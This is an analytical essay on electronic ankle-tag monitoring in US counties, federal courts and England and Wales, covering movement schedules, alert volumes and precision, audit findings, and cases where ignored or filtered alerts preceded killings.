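Cook County, which includes Chicago, introduced fixed days for errands in January 2022. The Sheriff's Office's *Electronic Monitoring Program Placement* assigns people with odd booking numbers Monday and Wednesday from 8 am to 4 pm, and people with even numbers Tuesday and Thursday. Illinois law requires at least two days a week on which people in pretrial home confinement can go out for basic activities. The booking number is an arbitrary way to choose the days, but a standing permission means that wearers and staff don't have to handle a request for each outing. Some AI tools have a similar option to approve a type of action once and for all.

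The sheriff's office wanted 72 hours' notice for other trips. For work, it also wanted a court order and a signed letter from the employer with the hours, duties and a supervisor's contact details. The internal procedure, which The Intercept published as *Cook County Sheriff’s Policy Document on Movement for Those Under EM* (2022), told staff to contact the destination where applicable and confirm that the reason was legitimate. After a one-off trip, staff were supposed to check the GPS trace to confirm that the wearer had travelled directly there and back. Even an approved trip could therefore become a deviation if the wearer stopped along the way.

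The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in November 2026 that time in restrictive home confinement before trial counts towards a prison sentence, even for defendants who could leave home for up to 12 hours a day (Hecke, 2026, *Electronic monitoring counts toward prison sentence*). Cook County's chief prosecutor wants to repeal the state's legal protections for people on tags, according to *Chicago Tribune Calls to Repeal Human Rights Protections* (Coalition to End Money Bond, 2026), which defends those protections.

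*Punitive Surveillance* (Weisburd, 2022) collected 247 records from 101 agencies across the United States and found between six and 58 rules for people on tags, compared with a dozen or so standard rules for people on probation or parole without a tag. Most of the records gave no instructions for getting permission to leave home, and those that did required at least 24 to 48 hours' notice. Milwaukee allowed one hour a week for groceries and two for the laundromat. Louisville, Kentucky, did not let people go onto their porches or out to the bins, although ordinary GPS error would make it hard to tell whether someone was on the porch or in the living room.

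Most of the policies did not specify which violations might send someone back to jail, and very few explained what to do when the equipment failed. Weisburd openly criticizes tagging, which she regards as a form of incarceration. She acknowledges that her collection overrepresents some places and that written policies cannot show how individual officers depart from them.

### A week of 20 timed movements

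A detailed schedule can produce many alerts even if nobody commits a crime. Suppose someone makes ten trips a week, five to work and five to places such as a clinic, a church or a shop. Each trip has an approved time to leave home and an approved time to return, so there are 20 timed movements. If 5% of them fall outside the approved window, this person sets off one alert a week on average. A programme with 300 such people would get about 15,600 alerts a year.

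These people are not especially careless. If someone makes 20 scheduled movements a week, and each has an independent 5% chance of being early or late, the chance of a week without an alert is 0.95^20, or 36%. The chance of four weeks in a row without one is under 2%. Even someone who kept to 99% of the approved times would set off about ten alerts a year.

Suppose that ten of the 300 people each commit one crime during an unapproved absence. Only about ten of 15,610 alerts would be connected with a crime, a precision of 0.06%. This is lower than the 0.09% for the AI provider in the earlier example, even though a court or agency selected all 300 people for supervision. The precision is low because the tag checks people's movements, which are nearly all harmless.

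Requiring notice for schedule changes adds to staff's work. Suppose each person also has one change of plan a week, and half come up too late to ask permission. Staff would have 7,800 requests a year to check, which would take 1,300 hours at ten minutes each. The other 7,800 trips would either not happen or set off more alerts. A longer notice period would mean fewer requests, but more cancelled trips and more alerts.

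With an exclusion zone and no schedule, these alerts would occur only if a trip passed close to the zone. But the supervising officer would also get no alert if someone stayed out all night, which may matter when the court is worried about more than one victim or place.

### Work

The Florida researchers also interviewed 36 supervising officers and 105 people who were wearing or had worn tags. The National Institute of Justice's summary of the study, *Electronic Monitoring Reduces Recidivism* (2011), explains that the researchers visited probation offices and spoke to people whom officers sent to them. This was a convenience sample, so the percentages may not apply to all wearers in Florida.

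Of those interviewed, 22% said they had lost a job because of monitoring. About a third of this group (roughly seven people) blamed false alerts from lost signals, and 28% (roughly six people) blamed schedule rules that limited their hours, travel or flexibility. When the device lost its signal indoors, it sounded an alarm, and the wearer had to walk around outside for about 15 minutes until it found a satellite.

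Getting hired was a more common problem. Bales and colleagues found that 61% of wearers thought monitoring had made it harder to find a job, but the wearers mostly blamed employers' reactions to the device. Only about 12% of the reasons they gave concerned curfews or limited time to look for work. Florida's wearers had to carry a five-inch box in plain view, so a smaller device might have helped many of them more than a looser schedule. Three-quarters of wearers said monitoring had not changed how often they went to work.

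Smith and Robson interviewed 66 people in San Francisco whom courts had put on tags before trial between 2018 and 2020. This was also a convenience sample with no comparison group. The questions about schedules applied only to the 22 people under the closest supervision. Nearly half of those who answered had trouble finishing their errands in the time allowed, which for some was less than two hours a week, and 22% had trouble getting schedule changes approved. With so few people, one or two different answers would change these percentages a lot.

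The interviews are more useful for showing how a rule can keep someone out of a job. One man sometimes got only a day's notice of an interview, and when the programme office did not believe him, he had to ask the employer for another date. In another case, a judge approved a schedule change for an interview, but the sheriff's office refused it. Some delivery drivers had to choose between keeping their curfew and working in the evening, when the pay was best. Seven people did not look for work while on a tag.

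Seven others lost jobs because of monitoring. Four resigned and three were fired. One of those who resigned worked for Tesla in Fremont, but his tag kept showing that he had never been there. His supervisor confirmed that he was at work, yet the sheriff's office did not replace the tag, and he left because he was afraid of going to jail. Looser rules would not have fixed his faulty tag, though they would have helped the delivery drivers.

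Whether these losses make tagging a bad choice depends on the alternative. In about a third of the Florida cases, the person would otherwise have gone to prison and could not have kept an outside job. For the rest, the fair comparison is with supervision without a tag, and the interviews cannot show how many would have lost their jobs anyway.

### Daily life and family

A harmless deviation can still lead to a penalty. One man in San Francisco was walking past an organisation that could help him find housing, so he went in and registered. Because he had no permission for the stop, the sheriff's office confined him to his home and took away his privileges.

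Officers seem to overlook some lapses. In Smith and Robson's sample, 43% had trouble keeping their tags charged. Of these, 44% were reported for non-compliance, not much more than the 31% among everyone else. Among the few who had trouble over tampering, 80% were reported, compared with 33% of the others. Smith and Robson infer that officers usually gave a warning for a flat battery and reported lapses they thought more serious. This practice is an informal version of the guidelines Crump recommends, but wearers cannot know in advance which lapses an officer will forgive.

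Monitoring also burdens families. Of the Florida wearers with a partner, 43% described monitoring as a burden on the partner or the relationship, while 28% reported no effect. When asked about their children, 32% said monitoring had created distance or harmed the relationship, and 7% said it had helped because they were at home more. Alerts also frightened people at home. "Every time it goes off, we think the police are coming," one wearer told Bales and colleagues. When the device beeps, the family cannot tell whether it has only lost its signal.

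## What audits and alert logs show

The staff who receive an alert may know little more than the wearer's family about what set it off. The fullest recent figures on what happens after an alert are for England and Wales, in the National Audit Office's report of July 2026. They come from a review commissioned by the Ministry of Justice, which holds the tagging contracts. The review put the number of alerts at between 530,000 and 3 million a year, and found that software errors caused 3% to 10% of them.

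The top of that range is nearly six times the bottom, which suggests that the ministry does not know how many alerts its system sends. Poor records are one likely reason. Serco ran old and new computer systems side by side until late 2025, which made the data hard to reconcile. In February 2026 HM Prison and Probation Service, the agency that oversees tagging, was still unsure whether the data were being captured and processed correctly. The review may also have used more than one definition of an alert.

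The range works out to an average of 18 to 105 alerts a year for each of the 28,700 people on tags in March 2026, or between one every 20 days and two a week. If the review's figures date from mid-2025, when about 25,500 people had tags, the average is 21 to 118 a year. The imaginary wearer in the last section, with one alert a week, is well inside both ranges. A few people with faulty equipment or chaotic lives could account for a large share of the total.

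If a first check of each alert takes five minutes, 530,000 alerts would need about 27 full-time staff and 3 million would need about 150. Neither number is large for a service that costs £133 million a year. The later steps probably take longer, because Serco has to assemble the evidence, and then a police or probation officer has to read it and perhaps find the wearer.

### What happens to 1,000 alerts

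According to the review, 10% to 50% of alerts lead to a breach pack for the police or probation service. Only 20% to 27% of those packs have a recorded outcome, and nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action".

| | If 10% of alerts lead to a pack | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Closed without a breach pack | 900 | 500 |
| Breach packs | 100 | 500 |
| Packs with no recorded outcome | 73–80 | 365–400 |
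| Packs with a recorded outcome | 20–27 | 100–135 |
| Recorded as "no further action" | about 10–13 | about 50–65 |
| Recorded as some other response | about 10–14 | about 50–70 |

Most packs have no recorded outcome, so the share of alerts that lead to action could be anywhere from 1% to 45%. The low figure assumes that 10% of alerts lead to a pack and that officials ignored every pack without a recorded outcome, in which case they acted on about 10 of the 1,000 alerts. The high figure assumes that half of all alerts lead to a pack and that officials acted on every pack without a recorded outcome, which brings the total to about 450.

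If the recorded outcomes were typical of the rest, officials would act on slightly over half of all packs, or between 5% and 28% of alerts, but there is no good reason to think they are. Serious outcomes may be more likely to be recorded, because an officer who arrests someone has to fill in forms anyway. Or they may be less likely to be recorded, because the arrest may go into a police system and never reach Serco's, while "no further action" takes a few seconds to enter. In the probation service, administrators are supposed to prompt officers when a breach has had no recorded outcome for five days.

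The National Audit Office could not establish what share of wearers breach their conditions, what share of breaches get a response or how long officials take to respond, because the data were missing or incomplete. Alameda County in California had a similar gap in its records.

Even the 1% minimum cannot be compared with the imaginary AI provider's 0.09% precision, because the 1% includes any response to any kind of breach, such as a warning for a missed curfew.

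### How many alerts are false

The 3% to 10% covers software errors but not lost satellite signals, which also cause false alerts, so it is not the total share of alerts that are false. Auditors who visited a police force saw breaches there that had technical causes, so some of these faults get past the first check.

Mistakes in tagging orders could add to the number of low-value alerts. HM Prison and Probation Service estimates that one in four orders contains an error, and a new ordering system meant to prevent them still had an error rate of about 21% in May 2026. Court staff told the National Audit Office that they often type orders during live hearings, under time pressure. The auditors were mainly concerned that these errors delay the fitting of tags. But if a clerk typed 6 pm instead of 7 pm as the start of a curfew, a wearer who was obeying the court could set off an alert every evening,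 even with equipment that worked perfectly.

### Why "no further action" does not mean "false"

An officer might close a case without action because the tag was wrong and the alert was false, or because the alert was correct but the wearer had a good excuse for being late, such as a broken-down bus.

Other cases might deserve a response and not get one. Police and probation staff told the National Audit Office that they often lacked the capacity to respond promptly. The probation service was short of about 2,200 full-time staff in March 2026, and unmanageable workloads prevented 31% of its target appointments with offenders between 2023 and 2025. If the service filled those posts, officers might act on more of the same alerts, and precision measured by counting actions would then rise even though the tags were no better.

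Officers may also expect an arrest to change nothing. Police told the auditors that when someone breaches court bail, the court frequently imposes the same conditions again. The auditors could not check how often, because the ministry and the courts service do not routinely analyse those outcomes. Some bail breaches do end in custody, and the ministry expects police to have to deal with about 4,200 more of these a year after the Sentencing Act 2026, which expands the use of tags and court bail.

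Early breach notices lacked details that police needed to re-arrest someone, though police say this has improved. Probation staff at one office said breach packs were often long and hard to interpret. In such cases, "no further action" may reflect the quality of the paperwork more than the wearer's behaviour.

Officials can also act on a false alert, as the San Francisco man who gave up his job at Tesla feared they would. If alerts are judged by whether officials act on them, a false alert like this would count as a success.

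Investigators could measure precision better by fully examining a random sample of alerts, including those that staff would normally close. With 1,000 alerts, they could estimate the share that were real breaches to within about three percentage points. They would still have to decide which breaches mattered, and would be unable to check some explanations.

### What the contract rewards

Serco has become much faster at passing on alerts. In most months between August 2024 and July 2025, it sent fewer than half of its breach notifications within the time limits that would later apply. By April 2026 it was sending 98% of its notifications of non-compliance on time, according to performance data that the National Audit Office did not audit.

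Serco has 14 contractual targets, and several concern the speed or completeness of its work on breaches. None measures how many of its notices turn out to be useful, so under these targets the company can lose money for sending a notice late but not for sending an unnecessary one. This suggests that staff have a reason to pass on alerts they are unsure about, though the auditors did not report seeing them do so.

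The review's figures fit it only loosely. Staff close at least half of all alerts without a breach pack, so they are filtering out many. Serco also counts breaches in 24-hour periods, so there may be fewer packs than alerts partly because several alerts about the same evening are combined.

### The case for handling alerts by risk

At the police force they visited, the auditors saw long gaps in the monitoring of high-risk offenders alongside short gaps and technical faults. Staff often seemed to handle them all in much the same way, though police have discretion to respond differently. In announcing the report, the National Audit Office said that the high volume of alerts and notifications generated significant work of limited value. Its three site visits, to a probation centre, Serco and a police station, are weak evidence for how every force works, though it also held 33 interviews and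 reviewed more than 800 documents.

The auditors recommended that HM Prison and Probation Service consider a risk-based approach to alerts and breaches across the whole system, while still protecting the public. For example, staff might respond quickly to an hour's absence if the wearer had threatened a former partner, but just note it on file if he had stolen from shops.

One obstacle is that nobody is in charge of the whole process. The ministry cannot set response times for police forces and courts because they are independent of it, and forces have no agreed way to decide which breaches to deal with first. Officials also disagree about how fast the system is supposed to be. Some told the National Audit Office that they expected the police or probation service to act immediately after a breach, although the contract gives Serco more than a day to send the details.

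The missing outcomes are a more basic problem. To judge whether they could safely ignore absences of under 30 minutes, for example, the police would need to know how often such absences preceded a crime, compared with longer ones. HM Prison and Probation Service reviews serious further offences (grave crimes by people under supervision) for links to tagging failures, and it has not identified an increase in these offences linked to such failures. But because the reviews start from crimes, they cannot show how many similar alerts were not followed by one, and they leave out less serious offences.

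Tagging could still be worthwhile even if few alerts led to anything useful. Ministry evaluations in 2025 found that radio tags were associated with reoffending rates about 8 percentage points lower for people on suspended sentences and 11 points lower for those on community orders. The evaluations could not fully separate the tag's effect from the curfew's, and one that used court reconvictions found smaller differences. Wearers may behave better because they expect someone to notice a breach, even if most breaches get no response.

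Location records can also help without any alert. In one scheme, police compare the GPS traces of convicted burglars, thieves and robbers with the locations of new crimes. The National Audit Office cites an estimate that this avoided 16,000 unnecessary arrests, because officers could rule out suspects who had been somewhere else. The police start with a known crime, so they don't have to search through many harmless movements for signs of one.

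### People who set off no alerts

People without a working tag are missing from the alert figures. In March 2026, HM Prison and Probation Service was reviewing about 8,900 cases with an active tagging order but no tag, around 24% of everyone who was supposed to have one. Some were old cases that staff had forgotten to close, but the 8,900 also left out people whose devices had been disconnected for 14 days or more, whom the service still counted as tagged.

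The Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice*, published on 29 October 2026, combines an inspection of how police respond to breaches of tagged bail with one of how probation staff use tags. It reports that 27,847 people were on electronic monitoring in June 2026, over 2,300 more than a year earlier. Using that figure barely changes the range of alerts per person, which becomes 19 to 108 a year. The police inspection examines each step of a force's response and whether victims hear about breaches.

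The inspectors found long delays before monitoring began. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late*, they examined 180 cases and judged that only 55% of GPS and radio tags had been fitted promptly. About one person in five waited more than two weeks. In nearly one case in ten, nobody had assigned equipment five months after monitoring was supposed to start. The inspectors made 30 recommendations to police leaders, the ministry and the prison and probation service.

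These delays make a fall in alerts hard to interpret. Wearers might have been keeping to their curfews, or the software might have improved, but alerts would also fall if Serco fitted fewer tags or more wearers let their batteries run flat for weeks.

### The police workload in London

Sir Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, says his officers are dealing with "over 100 tag breaches a day" (Black Country Radio, *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*, October 2026). The force has begun to set aside most curfew and battery breaches of under an hour. If each breach took one officer an hour, 100 breaches would fill 12 or 13 eight-hour shifts a day.

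Rowley's figure, which comes to at least 36,500 breaches a year in London alone, is also a rough check on the national range. Serco would send 53,000 breach packs a year across England and Wales at the review's lowest estimate, 10% of 530,000 alerts. London has about 15% of the population, so it is unlikely to account for more than two-thirds of the packs. Either the national total is well above that estimate, or Rowley was counting something broader, such as the first notifications that Serco sends before the packs. He was also speaking as a police chief worried about the pressure that early prison releases put on his force.

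Some breaches that reach officers have innocent explanations. Black Country Radio gives the examples of a wearer who went to hospital and one who stepped just outside the property boundary. It does not say how common such cases are.

### Federal defendants in the United States

American federal courts have a similar gap in their records, according to *Pretrial Supervision* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. About a quarter of the people federal courts released before trial between 2018 and 2022 had to wear or use a monitoring device. Officers have to investigate immediately when a device sends a "key alert", which may indicate a violation. Key alerts often arrive outside working hours, and a failed GPS or mobile phone connection can cause them.

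GAO surveyed the chiefs of all 93 district offices that supervise defendants before trial, and 79 replied. It asked how challenging they had found various problems, including faulty connections, over the past year. The answers show which problems chiefs find hard to deal with, but not what share of alerts each problem causes. The courts' central administrative office could not supply that share because it did not fully collect data on the causes of key alerts. It also did not track how long officers spent on these alerts, so it could not properly account for this work when deciding how many staff each district needed.

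GAO recommended that the office record both. In December 2025 all four of its recommendations were still open, but a few districts had started to use a new case management system that asks officers for the cause of some alerts. After each alert about possible tampering, the officer has to choose a finding from a list, which includes:

- **Tampering:** the officer has verified that someone interfered with the equipment.
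- **Other non-compliance:** the wearer broke a different rule, for example by moving equipment without permission.
- **Unintentional, caused by the wearer:** there was no violation, as with accidental damage, medical needs or an approved move.
- **Caused by an officer.**
- **Caused by the environment.**

The first two categories are violations and the other three are not, so the courts will be able to calculate what share of tamper alerts come from real violations. The courts plan to extend the list to all key alerts after this first test, and expect every district to have the new system in 2027. The list will be less useful for judging danger, because someone who moves the equipment to another room to make space for a sofa could be put in the same category as someone who moves it to stay out all night.

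The courts produce monthly reports on how quickly officers close key alerts, and managers can see how many each officer receives. But the total time an investigation takes varies a lot, because some alerts require a visit to inspect or replace the device. The administrative office told GAO that it wants to record this time without making officers enter more data, since it is already worried about their workload.

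### What the lack of new charges shows

GAO also found that 92% of federal defendants on monitoring had no new criminal charges while under supervision. This is a share of people, not of alerts, but it gives a rough idea of how few alerts could have signalled a crime. If 1,000 defendants each spent a year on a tag and set off 18 alerts, the low figure for England and Wales, there would be 18,000 alerts. At GAO's rate, 80 of the defendants would get new charges. Even if every one of the 80 set off an alert during the alleged crime, only 80 alerts, or 0.4%, would be connected with one. The real share might be higher, because key alerts are a narrower category than the alerts counted in England and Wales.

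The 92% figure has no comparable group without tags, so it cannot show whether the tags kept defendants from offending, as a supporter of tagging could argue, or whether judges tagged people who would not have offended anyway, as an opponent could argue. It also does not measure whether defendants came to court, and ensuring that they do is one of the main purposes of supervision before trial. A defendant who runs away might get no new charge, but an alert that he had left home at midnight would have been well worth investigating.

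## Missed alerts and attempts to cut their number

Few alerts deserve an urgent response, and officers sometimes miss one that does. For *AP Impact* in 2013, Caruso and Riccardi asked agencies across the United States how many alerts they received. Twenty-one agencies had logged 256,408 alerts in April from 26,343 wearers, or about ten per wearer. The reporters also described killings that followed unanswered alerts. Officials often blamed the number of alerts. But in some cases a filter had removed the wrong alerts or nobody had the job of responding, and fewer alerts would not have solved either problem.

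### Colorado: a tamper alert treated as a repair

Evan Ebel left prison in Colorado on 28 January 2013. Parole officials put his chance of committing another crime at two in three and gave him the most intensive supervision, with daily phone calls and weekly drug tests. The Associated Press' *Colorado Suspect Slipped Ankle Monitoring Bracelet* sets out what happened that March:

- **14 March:** At 1.54 pm the monitoring company sends a tamper alert. That night, officials leave Ebel a message telling him to come in two days later and have the tag repaired.
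- **15 March:** Ebel misses his daily call for the first time.
- **16 March:** He misses the repair appointment.
- **17 March:** Staff record the missed appointment. By then someone has shot dead Nathan Leon, who was delivering a pizza.
- **18 March:** Officers contact Ebel's father, who fears his son has fled.
- **19 March:** Officers search Ebel's flat in the afternoon and conclude that he has gone. Hours later, a gunman kills Tom Clements, the head of the state's prisons, at his front door.
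- **20 March:** The state issues a warrant for Ebel's arrest.

Ebel died after a shootout with police in Texas the next day, and he had the gun that killed Clements. Other accounts differ on some details. The Gazette's *DOC changes parole policy in wake of Clements killing* reports that no officer tried to call him until 16 March, and The Durango Herald dates the warrant to after his death. The Associated Press gives the fullest timeline, based partly on official records.

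The tag worked and the company passed on the alert at once, but the parole division treated it as a probable fault. Tim Hand, who ran the division, told KRDO, a local television station, that officers had expected Ebel to call because he had followed the rules for nearly two months. A fault was a reasonable first guess, since a battery problem can also cause a tamper alert. But the missed call and the missed appointment made a fault much less likely, and officers still took three more days to search his home.

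The number of alerts is a weaker explanation. Colorado's 212 parole officers received about 15,000 a month, or two to three a day per officer, compared with about 17 a day for each field officer in Delaware. Officials gave conflicting figures for tamper alerts. The Associated Press reported 817 a month, while The Durango Herald reported records of about 600 in six months. Even the higher figure is only about four a month per officer. However, officers with high-risk parolees had an average of 35 each, against an industry standard of 20, so they may have been short of time for other reasons.

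### Syracuse: a five-minute filter

Federal probation officers in Syracuse, New York, were supervising David Renz, who faced child pornography charges. Lost satellite signals had caused so many alerts that the officers asked the monitoring company to contact them only about alerts that lasted more than five minutes. Caruso and Riccardi report that the officers then missed 46 alerts from Renz's tag in nine weeks, including one when he took it off in March 2013. He then killed a woman and raped her ten-year-old daughter, and pleaded guilty that July.

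A five-minute limit makes sense for lost satellite signals, which often come back by themselves. It makes less sense for tamper alerts, because one that stops after a minute could mean that the wearer opened the strap and closed it again.

Apart from the filter's failure, an official review found that Renz's tag had sent multiple tamper alerts over several weeks, and that the office usually did nothing about them. At most, an officer told him to "stop messing with the transmitter". Nobody inspected the equipment or recorded the alerts in his file. A better filter would therefore have sent more tamper alerts to an office that was already neglecting them. An audit in 2010 had found other lapses there, including missed visits to people on tags. After the murder, the office retrained its staff and dismissed or demoted some of them.

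### Florida: notices switched off and nobody on duty

In Orange County, Florida, corrections staff received so many alerts that they turned off all real-time notices except those about attempts to remove a tag. Bessman Okafor, who was awaiting trial for a home invasion, then broke his curfew 53 times in a month without any response. Prosecutors said that during one of these outings, in September 2012, he shot three people and killed one of them, a 19-year-old who was due to testify against him. Okafor pleaded not guilty. Brookings' *Decades later, electronic monitoring of offenders is still prone to failure* gives the death toll as three, but Caruso and Riccardi, who covered the case at the time, reported that three people were shot and one died.

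Okafor's case combined all three problems. Staff had too many alerts, and their filter removed every curfew-breach alert. An internal investigation also found that no officers were on duty to respond after 9 pm, so a notice sent at midnight would have waited until morning anyway. The programme was so short of staff that it did not schedule disciplinary hearings for rule-breakers. Even without real-time notices, the county could have discovered that Okafor was ignoring his curfew by counting each wearer's breaches every week, which would probably have put him near the top of the list.

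In the nearby city of Apopka, police accused another tagged man of a shooting on Easter Sunday 2013. The main problem seems to have been that nobody was responsible for responding. A small private company had one person on call for 81 wearers and no system for telling the police or the courts about violations. After the shooting, the company took six hours to tell anyone that the suspect had removed his tag and disappeared. The chief judge suspended nearly all tagging of defendants in the area.

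### Los Angeles: thousands of alerts a day

Probation officers in Los Angeles County received thousands of alerts a day and ignored or deleted many of them, according to Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms*, which draws on newspaper and agency reports. Officers could not easily tell whether a wearer had run away or walked into a building that blocked the signal. In 2013, 80 people removed their tags, and one person went unmonitored for 45 days. Even if the county received only 1,000 alerts a day and each removal caused one, removals would account for about one alert in 4,600.

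In this county, the main problem was the number of alerts. In November 2013 the probation department told its supplier, Sentinel, that one tag in four was faulty. Sentinel blamed badly trained officers and wearers who did not charge their tags properly, but it also supplied newer models. Prohibited areas also added to the number of alerts. The county had about 4,900 of them, including schools and parks, and a probation officer said that riding one metro line would set off ten alerts.

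### What case reports cannot show

Most of these reports begin with a crime and work back to an earlier alert. Nobody writes about an officer who ignores a tamper alert and turns out to be right. Even at the lower count, Colorado had about 600 tamper alerts in six months, and only Ebel's became national news. The Niskanen Center counts at least 25 killings by people on tags in the United States between 1989 and 2009. Nobody can work out how dangerous it was to ignore an alert without knowing how many alerts officers ignored over those years.

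Case reports can also make a crime look easier to prevent than it was. If an officer had gone to Ebel's flat within two hours, Ebel might already have left, and the tag he had taken off could not show where he was. An earlier warrant would have given the police several days to look for him, but they might still not have found him. Supporters of tagging say that many of the people in these cases would have been free on bail or parole anyway, with less supervision. But case reports also leave out any burglary or assault that nobody connected with an ignored alert.

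A fairer test is to check how staff handled alerts from a group of wearers, whether or not those wearers committed a crime. Auditors in Tennessee did this for 68 people on GPS tags, who set off 11,347 alerts in ten months, or about four a week each. Officers had failed to clear or confirm 80% of the alerts, though this figure does not show how many of those mattered. The auditors also found that staff skipped other required supervision of people on tags, such as checking that sex offenders attended counselling.

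### Wider zones and better location data

The Niskanen Center suggests widening inclusion zones from a radius of 50 feet to 100 feet. If a wearer is at the centre of the zone, and GPS errors in each direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 feet, about 4.4% of readings would fall outside the 50-foot circle and about four in a million outside the 100-foot one. However, the larger circle covers four times the area, so the wearer might be able to visit a neighbour without setting off an alert. The Center thinks most agencies could safely accept that, but it gives no figures from an agency that has tried the wider zone. Widening an exclusion zone would produce more alerts.

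Real GPS errors can be much larger. If the tag places someone five blocks from work, it will send an alert whichever radius is used. The Center expects that adding Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and motion sensors to tags would largely eliminate these errors, and notes that iPhones get 70% of their location fixes from Wi-Fi. But it does not say how many alerts the newer tags have prevented. Better location data may also not help with lost phone connections. In GAO's survey, 68 of 79 chiefs found poor mobile service moderately or extremely challenging, and 54 said the same of poor GPS signals.

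Better installation might also prevent some false alerts. In 60 of 114 federal district reviews from 2017 to 2021, reviewers found that officers had not properly tested the equipment's range when they installed it. Federal officials and their contractor told GAO that equipment returned as faulty usually works, and the contractor said that only 3.6% of returned GPS units had actually failed. The contractor has an interest in saying this, however. When California tested tags from the manufacturer 3M in 2011, they failed 46 of 102 tests, according to Brookings, and the state replaced thousands of them.

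None of these changes would help the man whose bus broke down.

### Grace periods

A grace period holds back an alert for a set time and cancels it if the problem goes away. The Durango Herald describes an alert that a grace period could remove, about a parolee who is late to the office and arrives a minute later. London's police use a longer grace period, setting aside most curfew breaches of under an hour.

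The Syracuse case shows the danger of using the same limit for every kind of alert. A ten-minute wait matters little when someone is late home from work, but in that time a wearer could cut off a tag and leave, or reach a former partner's home. Wearers may also learn the limit and treat it as extra free time. An agency could measure the risk by still recording the alerts that a grace period removes and investigating a random sample of them. The officers in Syracuse do not seem to have done this, and in Florida nobody acted on the breaches that the filter hid.

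### Call centres and outsourced triage

Most federal districts use a call centre, where an employee of the contractor follows a script from the courts' administrative office and tries to resolve each alert within a set time. If the employee can't resolve it, the officer receives the alert and the employee's findings. Alerts about tampering or exclusion zones mostly go straight to the officer, so the centre is less likely to keep an alert like the one from Renz's tag from reaching the officer. Of the 79 chiefs who answered GAO's survey, 75 used the call centre, and 74 of these said it reduced their officers' work outside normal hours.

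The survey is better evidence than there is for the other remedies, but it covers only the chiefs' opinions about workload. It does not measure how often the centre closed an alert that an officer should have seen.

Outsourcing is also expensive. The Niskanen Center estimates that it costs $10 to $15 per person per day, two or three times as much as the equipment. A programme with 300 wearers would pay between $1.1 million and $1.6 million a year. Prison costs far more, about $82 per person per day, but a separate budget for triage is easy to cut. Tennessee closed its 24-hour screening centre in 2011 to save money, while lawmakers more than doubled the number of sex offenders who had to wear tags.

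### Faster handling for high-risk people

Federal districts can also put people they judge to pose no threat on a "low-risk" protocol, which gives officers longer to investigate six kinds of schedule alert, such as a late return. Officers can then deal with urgent alerts first, though the protocol does not remove any alerts. Auditors in England recommended considering a similar approach. An agency may wrongly rate someone as harmless, and GAO gives no results showing how often this happens.

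In the 2013 cases, officials had warnings about the people involved. Colorado had rated Ebel as high-risk and, according to IRE, an association of investigative journalists, assigned him a specially trained officer. In Florida, prosecutors had argued that Okafor was too dangerous to release. A risk rating makes a difference only if it changes how staff respond to alerts.

Because of Clements's death, Colorado began requiring officers to respond to every tamper alert within two hours. The deadline covered only tamper alerts, and a spokeswoman told reporters that the department could not move as quickly on every alert. If each response took two hours of an officer's time, 600 tamper alerts in six months would require less than one eight-hour shift a day across the state, while 817 a month would require nearly seven. Some of that work would be wasted, because tags can send tamper alerts during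 scheduled battery changes.

### Monitoring around the clock

A two-hour deadline is useful only if someone is on duty to meet it. From 2018 to 2022, 44% of the 1.1 million federal alerts came between 6 pm and 7 am. In 2013, state probation or parole officers in Kentucky and Ohio responded to alerts only during business hours.

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, is introducing 24-hour monitoring. County commissioner Adrian Garcia announced on 26 October 2026 that training had begun, according to *New 24/7 monitoring going into effect for Harris County suspects* (Wallace, 2026). The number of defendants on tags there more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to *Harris County electronic monitoring program doesn't track defendants who become fugitives* (Wallace, June 2026).

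Two murder defendants in the county had allegedly cut off their tags shortly before trial that spring. One, Lee Gilley, escaped to Italy. The other was Walter Pozos, whose tag began sending a tamper alert early on a Monday morning, two days before his trial, according to KPRC 2's *A 2nd Harris County murder defendant cuts off ankle monitor* (2026). Garcia argues in KPRC 2's *'We can still do more'* (2026) that both cases show tags can warn the authorities of a possible escape.

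Night staff could read such an alert at once, but they would also have to deal with flat batteries and lost signals. Other delays would remain, because prosecutors in Harris County have to ask a judge during a manhunt to order private tracking companies to hand over their records, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Second murder suspect this month vanishes*. Training had only just begun in October, so it is too early to judge the results.

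*Who's Watching?* (Holden, 2026), an investigation of tagging in Maricopa County, Arizona, came out on the same day as Garcia's announcement. It reported on an accused murderer who cut off his GPS tag four years ago and is still missing. Once someone abandons a tag, it no longer shows where they are, so its last location becomes less useful the longer the police take to start looking.

### Exclusion zones instead of schedules

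Replacing a full schedule with exclusion zones would probably remove more alerts than any other change, but the number of zones matters. A wearer can easily avoid one victim's street, whereas the 4,900 prohibited areas in Los Angeles produced thousands of alerts a month. If tags there had sent alerts only when a wearer stayed in a zone for several minutes, most wearers passing through by train would not have triggered an alert, but officers might have missed a brief meeting.

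Exclusion zones also miss anything that happens outside them. In Okafor's case, zones around the homes of the witnesses against him might have been more useful than a curfew, if somebody had been on duty to respond. The California counties that use zones without house arrest could show how the two approaches compare, but the surveys of those counties covered policies and did not count alerts or missed crimes.

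### The case for swift and certain responses

Some supporters of tagging think officers should respond to every violation. The Niskanen Center argues that a mild penalty can work if it is swift and certain. When officers ignore most violations, wearers learn that they will probably not be punished, so violations increase and officers fall further behind. The Center prefers a short curfew, even of a single day, which can start immediately and need not interfere with work. Further violations would lead to a longer curfew or lost privileges, and persistent ones to a brief stay in custody. The Center reports that violations quickly fell to manageable levels in programmes that responded promptly to every one. If tagging programmes could achieve the same, responding to every violation would add work at first but reduce it later.

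Okafor's 53 curfew breaches fit this argument. A prompt response to the first few might have changed his behaviour, or at least shown the county that he was ignoring the curfew. The evidence from a GPS programme in Indiana is harder to interpret. Its 325 wearers set off 1,100 alerts in one month, and only ten led to enforced violations. Officers may have let hundreds of real violations pass, or most of the other 1,090 alerts may have come from lost signals and late buses, in which case officers were right not to punish anyone for them.

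Swift penalties therefore require a quick way to tell violations from harmless deviations. The Niskanen Center accepts that most alerts from older devices have technical causes, and wants agencies to reduce them. Harmless deviations are harder to deal with, because penalties cannot prevent causes such as a bus breaking down. Federal officials told GAO that they do not count public transport delays as violations, and that wearers often call or text their officers about them. A call or text takes little time, but the officer still has to decide whether to believe the wearer.

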